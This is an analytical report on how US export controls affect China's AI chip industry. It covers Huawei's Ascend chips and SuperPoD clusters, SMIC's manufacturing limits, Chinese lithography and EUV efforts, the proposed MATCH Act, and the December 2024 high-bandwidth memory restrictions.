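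Huawei also promises to double the performance of its chips every year. *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！韬定律立功性能翻倍，剑指英伟达* (李, 2026) reports that the Ascend 960DT is due in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule. It would about match an H100. The 970 would equal two H100s in 2028 and the 980 four in 2029, but Nvidia's average chip in 2026 already equals 3.9 H100s. SMIC can contribute little to Huawei's gains, since Epoch AI expects its next process, N+4, to fit only 20% more transistors into the same area. Most of the fourfold increase from the 950 to the 970 has to come from larger dies or more dies in each package, and either would bring back the yield problem that the 950 was designed to avoid.

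### Linking thousands of weaker chips

Huawei may not need to match Nvidia's chips if it can leapfrog Nvidia, meaning overtake it by a different technical route. Its most developed attempt at this is the SuperPoD, a large group of chips joined by a fast network so that they work almost like one computer.

Training a large model takes tens of thousands of chips, which spend much of their time waiting for data from one another. Nvidia puts its fastest connections inside a rack of 72 chips. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, introduced in 2025, connects 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks, partly with optical cables. It does about 300 quadrillion 16-bit operations a second, compared with about 180 quadrillion for the Nvidia rack of the same period. But it needs more than five times as many chips and, according to Tom's Hardware, nearly four times as much power, so each operation uses more than twice as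 much electricity. China can probably supply the electricity. Huawei said in September 2026 that customers had installed more than 1,000 SuperPoDs based on the 910C (TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026)). At full size, they would contain at least 384,000 chips.

Its successor, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, was to connect 8,192 chips. Xu said it would have 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's next system, the NVL144, according to zhangxinyue (2025). The "144" in the name refers to dies, and the Nvidia system has 72 packaged chips, so Huawei planned to use 114 times as many chips for 6.7 times the computing power. By Huawei's figures, one Nvidia chip therefore has the computing power of about 17 Ascend chips. Epoch AI independently estimates that the ratio will be 17.5 in 2027.

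Size also changes how the network behaves. In Nvidia's rack and in the CloudMatrix 384, all the chips can send data to one another at full speed at the same time. Huawei cannot build such a network for 8,192 chips. Its design joins 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group of 1,024 chips, and eight groups in a SuperPoD. Huawei advertises a connection of 2 terabytes a second per chip, or about 1 terabyte a second in each direction, but this is the rate at which a chip can put data into the network. Data for a distant chip passes through shared links that may be congested, and Huawei has not published measurements of how much gets through.

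The SuperPoD design suits many recent models, which consist of many smaller networks called experts and send each piece of text to only a few of them. When the experts are spread over many chips, each chip holds less, and the messages between chips are short, so bandwidth matters less. A SuperPoD could therefore run these models better than expected from its chips' specifications. Morgan Stanley analyst Charlie Chan goes further, arguing that the "effective gap is narrowing" because of advances in packaging, networking and software (The Straits Times).

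Huawei has so far delivered smaller systems than it announced. Xinhua's *中 화웨이, 차세대 AI 컴퓨팅 인프라 '성텅960슈퍼팟' 공개* (2026) gives the previous maximum as 1,024 chips, the size of one of the eight groups in the planned network. Huawei's 2025 plan gave the next model, the Atlas 960, 15,488 chips. The version it launched in September has up to 4,096 and does 8 quintillion 8-bit operations a second (Huawei, 2026). That is about as much as 4,000 H100s, or as the 8,192-chip Atlas 950 would have done. Some of the new system's engineering is impressive. Huawei converts electrical signals to light a few centimetres from the processor, and says this replaces 48,000 optical modules with 5,500 components and saves more than 550 kilowatts.

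SuperPoDs are probably where Huawei competes best with Nvidia, as Epoch AI acknowledges, but they are a weak example of leapfrogging. Google already links 9,216 of its own AI chips in one system, and Nvidia has had less reason to build very large systems because its chips are stronger.

More importantly, linking chips raises their utilisation, the share of their theoretical speed that they achieve in practice, but does not increase the number of chips. Huawei says its network lifts utilisation in a cluster of 100,000 chips from 20% to 35%, according to 李. That would be a large improvement for a company training a model. But even if every Ascend chip made in 2026 ran at 100% utilisation, which is impossible, and every Nvidia chip at 35%, the total computing power of Huawei's output would rise only from just under 4% of Nvidia's to 11%.

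### Stacking logic

Huawei's other route is a technique it calls LogicFolding, which splits a circuit between two layers of silicon stacked face to face. Copper pads on one layer bond directly to pads on the other. Twice as many transistors can then fit in the same area. Some signals also travel a short distance between the layers instead of a long one across the die, which saves time and energy.

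The technique is due to appear first in phone chips. For the 2026 generation of its Kirin processors, Huawei reports 238 million transistors per square millimetre, up from 155 million the year before. It also reports a 41% cut in power and a 13% increase in peak clock speed, though Epoch AI points out that the chip can't deliver both at once. The power saving applies at a lower voltage and the extra speed at full voltage.

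Huawei aims to reach 400 million transistors per square millimetre by 2031, which it compares to a 1.4 nm process. This figure can mislead because it counts the transistors in all the layers but divides by the area of only one. The transistors are no smaller, and the foundry has to make two pieces of silicon instead of one, so a wafer contains no more transistors than before. LogicFolding may give Huawei better chips, but it doesn't increase the number SMIC can make.

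AI chips are also much harder to stack than phone chips. At the defect rate Epoch AI assumes, 70% of phone dies work. If the foundry bonds whole wafers without sorting the dies first, both layers work in about half of two-layer phone stacks, 12% of stacks with dies the size of the 950's, and less than 2% of stacks with the largest dies a foundry can print. Bonding failures reduce these yields further. Heat is another obstacle, since an AI chip gives off hundreds of watts and a phone chip perhaps 10. Huawei therefore plans to refine the method on phones for several years before using it in the Ascend line in 2030, with the 990.

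Huawei would leapfrog Nvidia only if Nvidia kept making chips with a single layer of logic in the meantime. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to stack logic in 2028 with its Feynman generation, using TSMC's 1.6 nm-class process. Two layers made with that process would hold over 500 million transistors per square millimetre, more than Huawei's target for 2031.

The export controls seem to have influenced Huawei's choice. They don't cover most of the machines for bonding wafers and dies, which Epoch AI thinks helped make LogicFolding attractive. The Dutch company Besi, the leading maker of one type of bonding machine, made about 27% of its sales in China in the first half of 2025 and 45% by the fourth quarter. Some of those machines will go to memory makers, so the figures are only a rough guide to Huawei's plans. But they are consistent with controls on one technique pushing money towards another that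 Chinese companies can still buy tools for.

### Software and feedback

An AI chip also needs software that turns a developer's program into instructions for the hardware and divides the work among many chips. Nvidia's is CUDA, and Huawei's is CANN, first released in 2018. The quality of this software greatly affects how fast the chips run. In one test cited by Epoch AI, the same rack of Nvidia chips produced almost five times as much text per second with one program for running models as with another.

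Huawei's CANN software is years behind Nvidia's CUDA. The best-known result is DeepSeek's failed attempt to train a model on Ascend chips, despite help from Huawei's engineers. Nvidia leads partly because AI laboratories push its chips to their limits and find what slows them down, and Nvidia then fixes the problems and adjusts its next design. Huawei lacked such customers while Chinese laboratories could buy all the Nvidia chips they wanted.

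The most convincing way the controls could strengthen Huawei is by bringing it feedback from demanding users, which subsidies can't easily buy. There are signs that this has started. According to Tom's Hardware, DeepSeek tuned its V4 model, released in April 2026, for Ascend chips and gave Huawei, but not Nvidia, early access to it. Huawei published CANN's source code in August 2025 (Caixin Global, 2025), so outside programmers can find and fix faults. It also used some of the 950's scarce silicon for hardware that organises work in the same way as CUDA, which makes it easier to move programs from Nvidia's chips.

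CANN's developer community is still small. Huawei said in September 2026 that CANN had just over 5,000 active developers a month and that 61% of its developers now came from outside the company, a majority for the first time (李). Tom's Hardware had earlier reported that CANN had more than four million developers. Huawei gives a similar developer count, 4.16 million, for its Kunpeng general-purpose processors, so the two figures may have been confused.

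Much of the feedback so far concerns running models, because leading Chinese laboratories still train largely on Nvidia chips, as The Straits Times reports. Huawei would learn more about how its chips behave in very large groups if laboratories trained on them. Chinese policy, like the American controls, sends customers to Huawei. Beijing has told technology companies to limit Nvidia hardware to their operations abroad, according to Tom's Hardware, so some laboratories would be working with Huawei's CANN software even if Washington approved every sale.

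## Chipmaking machines and the ban on extreme ultraviolet lithography

SMIC makes Huawei's chips without EUV machines because it cannot buy them. ASML, the only company that sells them, told Reuters that no customer in China has ever received one (*Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power*, 2025). The Dutch government blocked the first sale in 2019, three years before the US controls on AI chips. Chinese factories could still buy most other chipmaking machines, so comparing China's progress in developing EUV machines with its progress on the others is a useful test of whether controls speed up domestic industry.

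### What an EUV machine does

A lithography machine projects a pattern from a plate called a mask onto a wafer coated with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical. The closest spacing of lines it can print in one pass is 2kλ/NA, where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics focus, and k depends on the rest of the process and cannot go below 0.25.

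The best DUV machines, called immersion machines, use light with a wavelength of 193 nm. They hold a layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises NA to 1.35. With k at 0.28, the formula gives a minimum spacing of about 80 nm, which SMIC gets around with multipatterning. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, and ASML's standard EUV machine has an NA of 0.33, which gives a minimum spacing of about 23 nm.

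EUV light is hard to produce and easily absorbed. The machine fires lasers at molten tin 50,000 times a second, turning it into a 200,000 °C plasma that emits the light. TrendForce (2025), a market research firm, explains that air and glass absorb EUV, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. The mirrors take months to make, and even a good one absorbs about 30% of the light, so less than 3% remains after ten mirrors. The light source therefore has to be very powerful, or each wafer takes too long.

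ASML built its first working EUV prototype in 2001, and chips made with its EUV machines went on sale in 2019. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (2026) puts the number of components in each machine at more than 100,000 and the number of suppliers at 5,100. TSMC, Intel and Samsung invested in ASML to sustain the work, while its Japanese rivals Canon and Nikon never produced a commercial EUV machine. ASML also bought its light-source supplier and owns 24.9% of the German company that makes the mirrors and supplies EUV optics only to ASML. A competitor therefore has to recreate the suppliers as well as the machine.

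### Which machines China can buy

The United States began pressing the Netherlands to block EUV sales in 2018. In October 2022 it restricted exports of American tools for making advanced chips, but Chinese factories could still turn to Japanese and Dutch suppliers until Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own controls. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands began requiring them for newer immersion machines that September. In October 2023 Washington extended its rules to some older ASML models bound for advanced factories. The Dutch government took over licensing those models in September 2024.

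| Equipment | Availability to Chinese factories |
|---|---|
| EUV machines | None |
| Newer immersion DUV machines | Blocked by the Dutch licensing rules |
| Older immersion DUV machines, such as ASML's NXT:1980Di | Available under licence to factories making older chips |
| Etching, deposition and inspection tools | Largely available for older chips; restricted for advanced ones |

The NXT:1980Di is the weak point in this system because it can make ordinary 28 nm chips and, with multipatterning, 7 nm chips as well. The controls on it therefore depend on where it goes and how the owner uses it, which is harder to check than the model number.

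### Buying machines before the rules took effect

Chinese companies responded by buying foreign machines while they could. China's share of ASML's revenue rose from about 14% in 2022 to 26% in 2023 and 36% in 2024, according to ASML's annual reports. It fell to 29% in 2025, according to Index.vn's *China's imports of semiconductor manufacturing equipment rise from Southeast Asia*. ASML expects it to be about 20% in 2026.

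Stockpiling probably explains much, but not all, of the rise. In 2023 ASML also filled old Chinese orders when customers elsewhere postponed theirs. The later fall partly reflects the AI boom, which raised ASML's sales to everyone else.

China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, according to the AI Futures Project. If a 7 nm wafer needs 40 passes through an immersion machine, and one machine completes 150,000 passes a month, SMIC would need about 16 machines for its expected capacity of 60,000 advanced wafers a month. A real factory would need more, and makers of memory and older chips use these machines too, but China's stock is large for the number of AI chips it makes. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* attributes China's 7 nm chips to ASML machines bought before the restrictions rather than to a Chinese advance in lithography.

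### Chinese machines, step by step

China also built up its own toolmakers. Their share of the Chinese market rose from 25% in 2024 to 35% in 2025, above the target of 30%, according to industry association figures in TrendForce's *China's Domestic Chip Equipment Adoption Beats 2025 Target at 35%* (2026). *China's semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase*, by the market research firm Yole Group, gives a lower figure of 23.2% for 2025, still nearly triple the 8% of 2021.

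These averages hide large differences between the steps of chipmaking:

| Step | Chinese share of the Chinese market, 2025 | Main Chinese suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning and photoresist removal | about 50% | NAURA |
| Etching | over 40% | NAURA, AMEC |
| Thin-film deposition | over 40% | NAURA, AMEC |
| Lithography | roughly 2% | SMEE, Yuliangsheng |

The cleaning figure is an analysts' estimate reported in *China reportedly mandates 50% domestic equipment rule for chipmakers* (Reuters, 2025). The etching and deposition figures come from *China's chip industry uses 35 percent domestically sourced equipment* (van Gerven, 2026).

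The 2% is a rough calculation because nobody publishes a comparable figure for lithography. State-affiliated buyers placed 421 orders for Chinese lithography machines and parts in 2025, worth about 850 million yuan ($120 million), according to Reuters. Chinese imports of chipmaking equipment from the Netherlands, most of it presumably from ASML, averaged nearly $6 billion a year from 2020 to 2025. The calculation leaves out private Chinese buyers, which would raise the percentage, and lithography machines from Japan, which would lower it.

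NAURA, China's largest toolmaker, increased its revenue by 30% in the first half of 2025, to 16 billion yuan, and was testing etching tools on SMIC's 7 nm line by the end of that year. AMEC, whose founders had worked for the American toolmakers Lam Research and Applied Materials, increased its revenue by 44%, to 5 billion yuan. By June 2026, more than 220 production lines were using AMEC's equipment, according to China Daily's *AMEC targets global expansion, eyes 60% coverage of high-end semiconductor equipment* (2026).

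SMEE has had much less success in lithography. The state backed its founding in 2002, and it built a prototype for 90 nm chips in 2011, but sales have been negligible. A Chinese semiconductor executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that "no chip manufacturer has ever dared to activate such a machine". SMEE now says that more than 90% of the key components in its machines for printing wafers are Chinese and that the machines are moving into volume production, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). But the share of Chinese components is weak evidence of how well a machine prints, and the remaining components could include the ones that are hardest to make.

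Huawei's network has moved faster. SiCarrier, a toolmaker that came out of Huawei, owns Yuliangsheng. In September 2025, SMIC was testing Yuliangsheng's 28 nm immersion machine. Potkin reports in *Exclusive-China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* (Reuters, July 2026) that a state-owned company called Aishengna has since taken in teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE and started production. Aishengna plans to build about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027.

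Potkin's source says Aishengna's machines need more testing and remain far from matching ASML's. If they worked as well as ASML's, 20 a year would be enough to transform SMIC's position. The AI Futures Project, writing before production began, compared Yuliangsheng's prototype to ASML's machines of 2007 and expected large-scale 7 nm production with Chinese immersion machines between 2032 and 2038.

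### Did the controls cause the growth?

Critics of the controls have their strongest case in toolmaking. New tools improve mainly by processing wafers in working factories, where engineers can find out what goes wrong. Chinese factories had little reason to try out domestic tools while they could buy better ones abroad. A former NAURA employee told Reuters that SMIC preferred American equipment and "would not really give Chinese firms a chance" until restrictions, which the employee dated to 2023, left factories with no choice. When Lam Research could no longer service its machines at some Chinese memory makers, NAURA developed replacements for one part that wears out.

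Some of the growth, however, comes directly from Chinese policy. Since 2025 officials have told companies that want to build or expand a factory that at least half of the new equipment must be Chinese. The rule is unpublished, and Reuters learned of it from three people familiar with the matter. It makes factories buy Chinese tools even where they could legally buy foreign ones. For older kinds of chip, Beijing wants the Chinese share of equipment to reach 70% by 2027, according to TrendForce (2026). In 2024 a national fund raised another 344 billion yuan ($49 billion) for the chip industry.

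Some of the toolmakers' gains probably also predate the October 2022 controls. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that Chinese firms' share of the world market rose between 2019 and 2024 by eight percentage points in polishing tools and by six each in deposition and in etching and cleaning. But the controls probably caused a large part of the growth, both directly and by making Beijing's 50% rule acceptable. Two decades of state support had brought the domestic share to only 8% by 2021, according to Yole Group, and the rule would have been much more expensive for Chinese factories when they could rely on foreign supplies.

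Cutting off foreign machines has not been enough to create a Chinese industry at every step of chipmaking. Lithography has had the longest and strictest ban, yet Chinese firms have gained least there. Controls seem to speed up domestic production when local firms are already close to a usable product, as they were in etching and cleaning. Where the technology is much harder, the demand exists but nobody in China can meet it yet.

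China's leading production lines also still depend on foreign tools. Officials relax the 50% rule for advanced factories because some of the tools those factories need have no Chinese version. A wafer has to pass through every step, so a factory with Chinese tools for nine steps out of ten still stops if it loses the foreign tool for the tenth. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese industry analyst interviewed in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), named "the most advanced high-end lithography machines" as a remaining bottleneck. The article appeared in the Global Times, a state-run newspaper with little reason to understate Chinese progress.

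### The EUV prototype

In December 2025 Reuters reported that a secret government project in Shenzhen had built an EUV prototype, with Huawei coordinating the companies and institutes involved. The team, which includes former ASML engineers working under false names, finished the machine in early 2025. It fills most of a factory floor and generates EUV light, but it had not produced a working chip by the time of the report. Its main weakness is its mirrors, because the project has struggled to obtain optics like those ASML gets from Germany. Many other parts come from old ASML machines or, through the second-hand market, from ASML's suppliers, so the prototype is not yet evidence that China could build such machines in quantity.

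The project's timing supports the critics. Reuters describes it as a six-year effort, which would put the start around 2019. The Dutch refusal came that year, and China also began aggressively recruiting foreign-based chip experts. But Made in China 2025 had already set domestic EUV machines as a goal in 2015, so the refusal probably made the work more urgent rather than starting it.

The latest public news comes from a different group, the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex, which showed a prototype light source with 90% Chinese components in October 2026. It is three to five years from mass production, according to Li's *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (2026). Its power is just over 15 watts. ASML was using 250-watt sources in 2018, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Kínai EUV fényforrás prototípust mutattak be* (2026). With the same optics and photoresist, each exposure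 would take about 17 times as long at 15 watts as at 250.

Langdao's laser produces 1,000 watts, about 2% of which becomes EUV light. At the same efficiency, a 250-watt source would need a 12,500-watt laser, which would create more heat and more tin debris that can dirty the mirrors. The prototype can run continuously for 100 hours, or about four days, while a factory needs a source that runs for most of the year. A complete lithography machine must also position wafers to within a few nanometres, thousands of times a day.

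Ahn Jin-ho, who studies EUV at Hanyang University in Seoul, suggests that China may be making such announcements to persuade Washington that the restrictions are pointless (Jo, 2026, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*). Ahn also notes that a South Korean company has developed an EUV source for inspection equipment and could make a similar claim, although it would mean little for commercial chip production.

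### How long it could take

Forecasts for Chinese EUV range from 2028 to 2044, largely because they concern different achievements.

| Achievement | Date | Source of the date |
|---|---|---|
| Working chips from the Shenzhen prototype | 2028 | Chinese government's goal |
| The same | 2030 | People close to the project |
| Mass production of Langdao's light source | 2029–31 | Langdao |
| "Pre-commercial" EUV machines | 2030 | Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis |
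| Machines fit for volume production | Unlikely before 2036 | Ahn |
| Large-scale production of 5 nm chips | 2037–44 | AI Futures Project |

Ahn's date comes from The Star's *China’s EUV goals not likely this decade* (2026), and the AI Futures Project reports Patel's. ASML's own machines were arguably pre-commercial from 2006 to 2019, so Patel's forecast could be right even if volume production comes much later.

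The AI Futures Project bases its range on ASML's history. Commercial development of EUV began with an industry consortium in 1997, and TSMC used it to make 5 nm chips 23 years later, in 2020. Adding 23 years to 2015, when Beijing set its goal, gives 2038, and adding 23 years to 2021, when Huawei-linked work expanded, gives 2044. The project's other method compares the Shenzhen prototype with ASML's demonstration machines of 2006–08, which came 12 to 14 years before TSMC's 5 nm chips. This gives 2037–39.

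The AI Futures Project acknowledges that one company's history is a weak basis for a forecast. Chinese engineers know which approach works and can skip failures such as ASML's attempt to use xenon instead of tin. They also have former ASML staff, a government that doesn't require an early profit, and AI systems that could help with software and simulation. These advantages could bring the date forward by years. But Chinese suppliers are weak even in materials for older machines, with less than 1% of the market for DUV photoresist. Epoch AI doesn't expect domestic advanced lithography to contribute usefully before 2030.

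ASML will also have improved its technology by then. Samsung and TSMC plan to join Intel in using ASML's newest EUV machines, which print finer lines and cost up to $400 million each, according to Ars Technica's *Top chipmakers embrace ASML’s $400M machines, agree to crucial chipmaking change* (2026).

### The proposal to cut off servicing

The MATCH Act, an April 2026 bill in the US Congress, would ban sales of immersion machines to SMIC, Huawei, CXMT and the chipmakers Hua Hong and YMTC, as well as servicing of the machines these companies already own, according to Tom's Hardware. It would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to adopt the same rules. Lithography machines need regular adjustment and spare parts, so a servicing ban would make the machines China already has less useful, which a sales ban cannot do.

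The bill has caused a dispute with Europe. The Dutch government calls the bill's reach unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). JP Morgan estimates that it would cut ASML's 2028 revenue by 10% (葉, 2026, *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*). In early December 2026, the bill's supporters were trying to attach it to the annual defence bill, but the vote may be delayed until 2027 (IO+, 2026, *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027*).

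ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, says the bill would speed up China's development of competing machines (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). ASML stands to lose sales, but the history of etching tools suggests Dassen is at least partly right. SMIC would have a much stronger reason to accept Aishengna's imperfect machines and help improve them. But the bill would hurt China much sooner than it helped. If the AI Futures Project's dates for immersion machines are right, SMIC's ASML machines would deteriorate for at least five years before Chinese ones could replace them on its 7 nm lines. If Aishengna's machines could replace them by 2028, the bill would gain Washington only a year or two.

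## The December 2024 control on high-bandwidth memory

By 2026 SMIC could make more Ascend dies than Huawei could use, because Huawei lacked the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to go with them. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of the world's HBM. Washington restricted HBM sales to China in December 2024, but Chinese firms had bought so much by then that the shortage became severe only in 2026.

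### Why an AI chip needs fast memory

An HBM stack typically contains eight or twelve dies of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers. The manufacturer etches narrow holes into each die, fills them with copper, thins the silicon until the copper shows on the other side, and joins the dies with tiny solder bumps. The copper columns, called through-silicon vias, let a stack exchange far more data with the processor than ordinary memory can send across a circuit board.

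All this makes HBM expensive. It accounts for about half the production cost of an AI chip, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory*. Epoch AI estimates that total spending on AI chip components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and that HBM made up about $20 billion of the increase.

Slow memory reduces a chip's performance more on some tasks than on others. A language model first processes the whole prompt at once, a stage called prefill. It then writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, a stage called decode. During decode, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again for each token.

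The two versions of Huawei's Ascend 950 show the difference because they compute at the same speed but have different memory. The table assumes a model with 80 billion parameters of one byte each, two operations per parameter for each token, a single user, and chips running at their theoretical peak.

| | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT |
|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | 1.6 | 4 |
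| Time to read all parameters once | 50 ms | 20 ms |
| Prefill: calculation for a 2,000-token prompt | 320 ms | 320 ms |
| Decode: calculation for one new token | 0.16 ms | 0.16 ms |
| Decode: tokens per second | 20 | 50 |

In prefill, the chip reads the parameters once for all 2,000 tokens, so calculation takes most of the time and the slower memory hardly matters. In decode, the 950PR spends 50 milliseconds reading the parameters for every 0.16 milliseconds of calculation.

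Operators reduce this waste by serving many users at once, so each reading produces a token for all of them. In this example, calculation would take as long as reading only with about 310 simultaneous users on the 950PR, or about 125 on the 950DT. But the chip must also store and repeatedly read data about each user's conversation, so it runs short of memory as users are added and conversations get longer.

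### What the rule restricts

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) took effect on 2 December 2024, but exporters did not have to comply with the HBM provisions until 31 December. The foreign direct product rule extends the control to stacks made in South Korea.

The threshold is a "memory bandwidth density" of 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS's December 5, 2024, Chip Controls*. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses an older generation of high-bandwidth memory, HBM2E. Each stack supplies about 400 gigabytes a second from roughly 110 square millimetres, a density of about 3.6. The rule therefore covers HBM2E, although Patel and colleagues say it covers only more advanced memory.

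Officials presume they will deny a licence when the buyer's headquarters or parent company is in China, and presume they will approve one when a foreign company wants HBM for its operations there. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* lets US and allied companies send stacks with a memory bandwidth density below 3.3 GB/s per square millimetre to packaging plants in China without a licence. If a Chinese-owned plant packages the chips, it must return them to the exporter. If the numbers of stacks sent and returned differ by more than 1%, the exporter must resolve the discrepancy before shipping more.

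HBM packaged with a processor falls under the rules for that processor. Smugglers can therefore attach HBM to a chip that needs no licence and leave the buyer to remove it. Patel and colleagues allege that two distributors, CoAsia and Faraday, supplied China with HBM on chips that did not work. They believe this particular trade stopped after they exposed it in 2025.

The rule also restricts some of the tools for making HBM, including machines that quickly etch the deep, narrow holes for through-silicon vias. The United States added 140 organisations to the Entity List the same day, but not CXMT, China's main DRAM maker. CXMT had expected to be listed and stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024, according to Patel and colleagues. In September 2025 it could still buy leading etching machines from Japan. The controls had thus largely removed CXMT's foreign competitors from the Chinese HBM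 market while leaving CXMT able to expand.

The Bureau partly justified the new restrictions by pointing to China's response to the earlier ones, which included building more factories and funding domestic toolmakers. This is direct evidence of escalation, because the earlier controls encouraged substitution and Washington then treated it as a reason to add more.

### More than ten million stacks

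Chinese firms began stockpiling high-bandwidth memory (HBM) long before the December 2024 control. Asia Business Daily's *Huawei, Baidu and Other Chinese Companies Stockpile Samsung Electronics HBM* reported in August 2024 that they had been doing so since early that year. China accounted for about 30% of Samsung's HBM sales in the first half of 2024.

Patel and colleagues put the eventual total at 13 million stacks, of which 11.4 million came directly from Samsung. Samsung shipped seven million of these in the month between the announcement and the compliance date. Huawei's 910C uses eight stacks. If packaging ruins a fifth of the stacks, as Epoch AI assumes, that month's shipments were enough for 700,000 chips, more than the 653,000 910Cs Huawei shipped in all of 2025.

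Epoch AI estimates how long the stockpile would last:

1. Huawei received 80% of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million.
2. In late 2024 and 2025 it built 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight, which contain 6.1 million stacks.
3. With a packaging yield of 80%, Huawei used 7.6 million stacks to make those chips.
4. The remaining 2.8 million stacks are enough for 280,000 910Cs in 2026.

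Epoch AI adds 150,000 chips to its estimate because HBM smuggled in 2025 let Huawei save some of its stockpile. It expects the stockpile to run out in 2026, which would make 2027 the first full year without it. Huawei's output in 2025 is therefore a poor guide to the control's effect.

### The shortage of 2026

Huawei prepared for the shortage by designing the 950PR to work without standard HBM. Epoch AI thinks the chip uses something close to LPDDR, the low-power memory found in phones, partly because a purported photograph shows the memory modules too far from the logic dies to be HBM. Huawei describes the memory in both versions as its own kind of HBM and has not disclosed who makes it, according to Reuters.

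CXMT is a plausible supplier because phone memory is one of its strengths. Its LPDDR5X chips match the published speeds of products from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, according to Yicai's *CXMT's USD4.3 Billion IPO Could Be Star Market's Second-Largest* (2026). Using phone memory for prefill saves HBM for the 950DT, but a data centre still needs chips with fast memory to generate the answers, so the 950PR reduces the need for HBM without eliminating it.

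CXMT has had more trouble with HBM. It planned to begin mass production of HBM3, the generation after HBM2E, in 2026, according to TechNode's *China's leading DRAM maker CXMT targets up to $42 billion valuation* (2025). Mujtaba's *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* reported a delay to the second half of that year. In August 2026, The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT had begun making small quantities of the next generation, HBM3E.

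Only 20% to 30% of CXMT's HBM3E meets specifications, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, according to people cited in Reuters' *Exclusive-China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). One of them said CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3. SK Hynix began mass-producing HBM3E in 2024, and it and Samsung have since moved on to HBM4. The Investor cites an estimate that CXMT is three to five years behind.

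The yield is low partly because HBM is stacked. If one bad layer ruins a stack of eight, and each layer succeeds with probability p, the yield is p⁸. A yield of 25% then means each layer succeeds 84% of the time, and a yield of 70% means each succeeds 96% of the time. CXMT could therefore raise its output quickly with moderate improvements at each step. China's other producer, XMC, is much smaller, and Epoch AI assumes it makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT.

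The shortage has raised the price of Chinese AI chips. Reuters reported in September 2026 that Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255) for a 950DT, 20% to 50% more than two months earlier. The 950PR's price had risen from about 60,000 yuan to over 80,000 since the start of the year, and the 910C's from about 90,000 to over 110,000. Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer, raised the price of its next chip by 20% to 30%, and the smaller firms MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX raised their prices by similar amounts.

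These prices weaken one of Huawei's better claims. Epoch AI had assumed that the 950DT cost $20,000, which gave it as much memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300. With the 950DT at $37,255, the B300 offers nearly twice as much bandwidth per dollar, and its advantage in 4-bit computing power per dollar rises from 3.4-fold to more than sixfold.

The control is only partly responsible for the price rises, because demand from AI companies has made memory scarce everywhere. Its effect is clearer in the prices unofficial sellers charge Chinese buyers for HBM, which are several times what buyers elsewhere pay, according to Reuters' sources.

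### How Epoch AI's memory model works

Epoch AI estimates what Huawei could produce with Chinese HBM alone. It starts with the number of wafers CXMT devotes to HBM, allows for defects, assumes Huawei gets a share of the memory, and divides that share among Ascend chips. It makes a similar calculation for Nvidia using the world supply. It then calculates the gap in computing power by multiplying Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM by its advantage in computing power per gigabyte.

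| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei using only Chinese HBM | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73× | 11× |
| Computing power per gigabyte | 2.7× | 9× |
| **Total computing power** | **about 200×** | **about 100×** |
| Memory bandwidth per gigabyte | 0.96× | 2.9× |
| **Total memory bandwidth** | **71×** | **32×** |

Chip numbers provide a rough check on the 2026 figures. In the model, Huawei has enough Chinese HBM for 240,000 950DTs with 96 gigabytes each, or 23 million gigabytes. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips contain about 1.7 billion gigabytes if each has 288, the capacity of its main 2026 models. That is about 74 times Huawei's total.

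In the model, Huawei's memory problem is much less severe by 2028, but its processors have fallen further behind Nvidia's. More memory would then help Huawei less, because Nvidia would get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte.

The result depends heavily on how fast CXMT expands. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis forecasts in which CXMT's HBM capacity grows from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a year later and 100,000 at the end of 2028. It also assumes that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip. If capacity grows evenly during 2026, CXMT starts about 86,000 HBM wafers between January and July, and wafers started later become chips in 2027. Including wafers started in late 2025, at most about 110,000 wafers go into 2026's chips, compared with 360,000 for a full year at the December rate. Epoch AI says its two timing assumptions reduce the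 2026 estimate by a factor of four.

The estimate may still be too high for 2026. The 950DT needs HBM3 or better, and in October CXMT was only preparing for limited production of HBM3E. CXMT will struggle to supply memory for 240,000 of these chips this year unless it is already making more HBM3 than public reports suggest.

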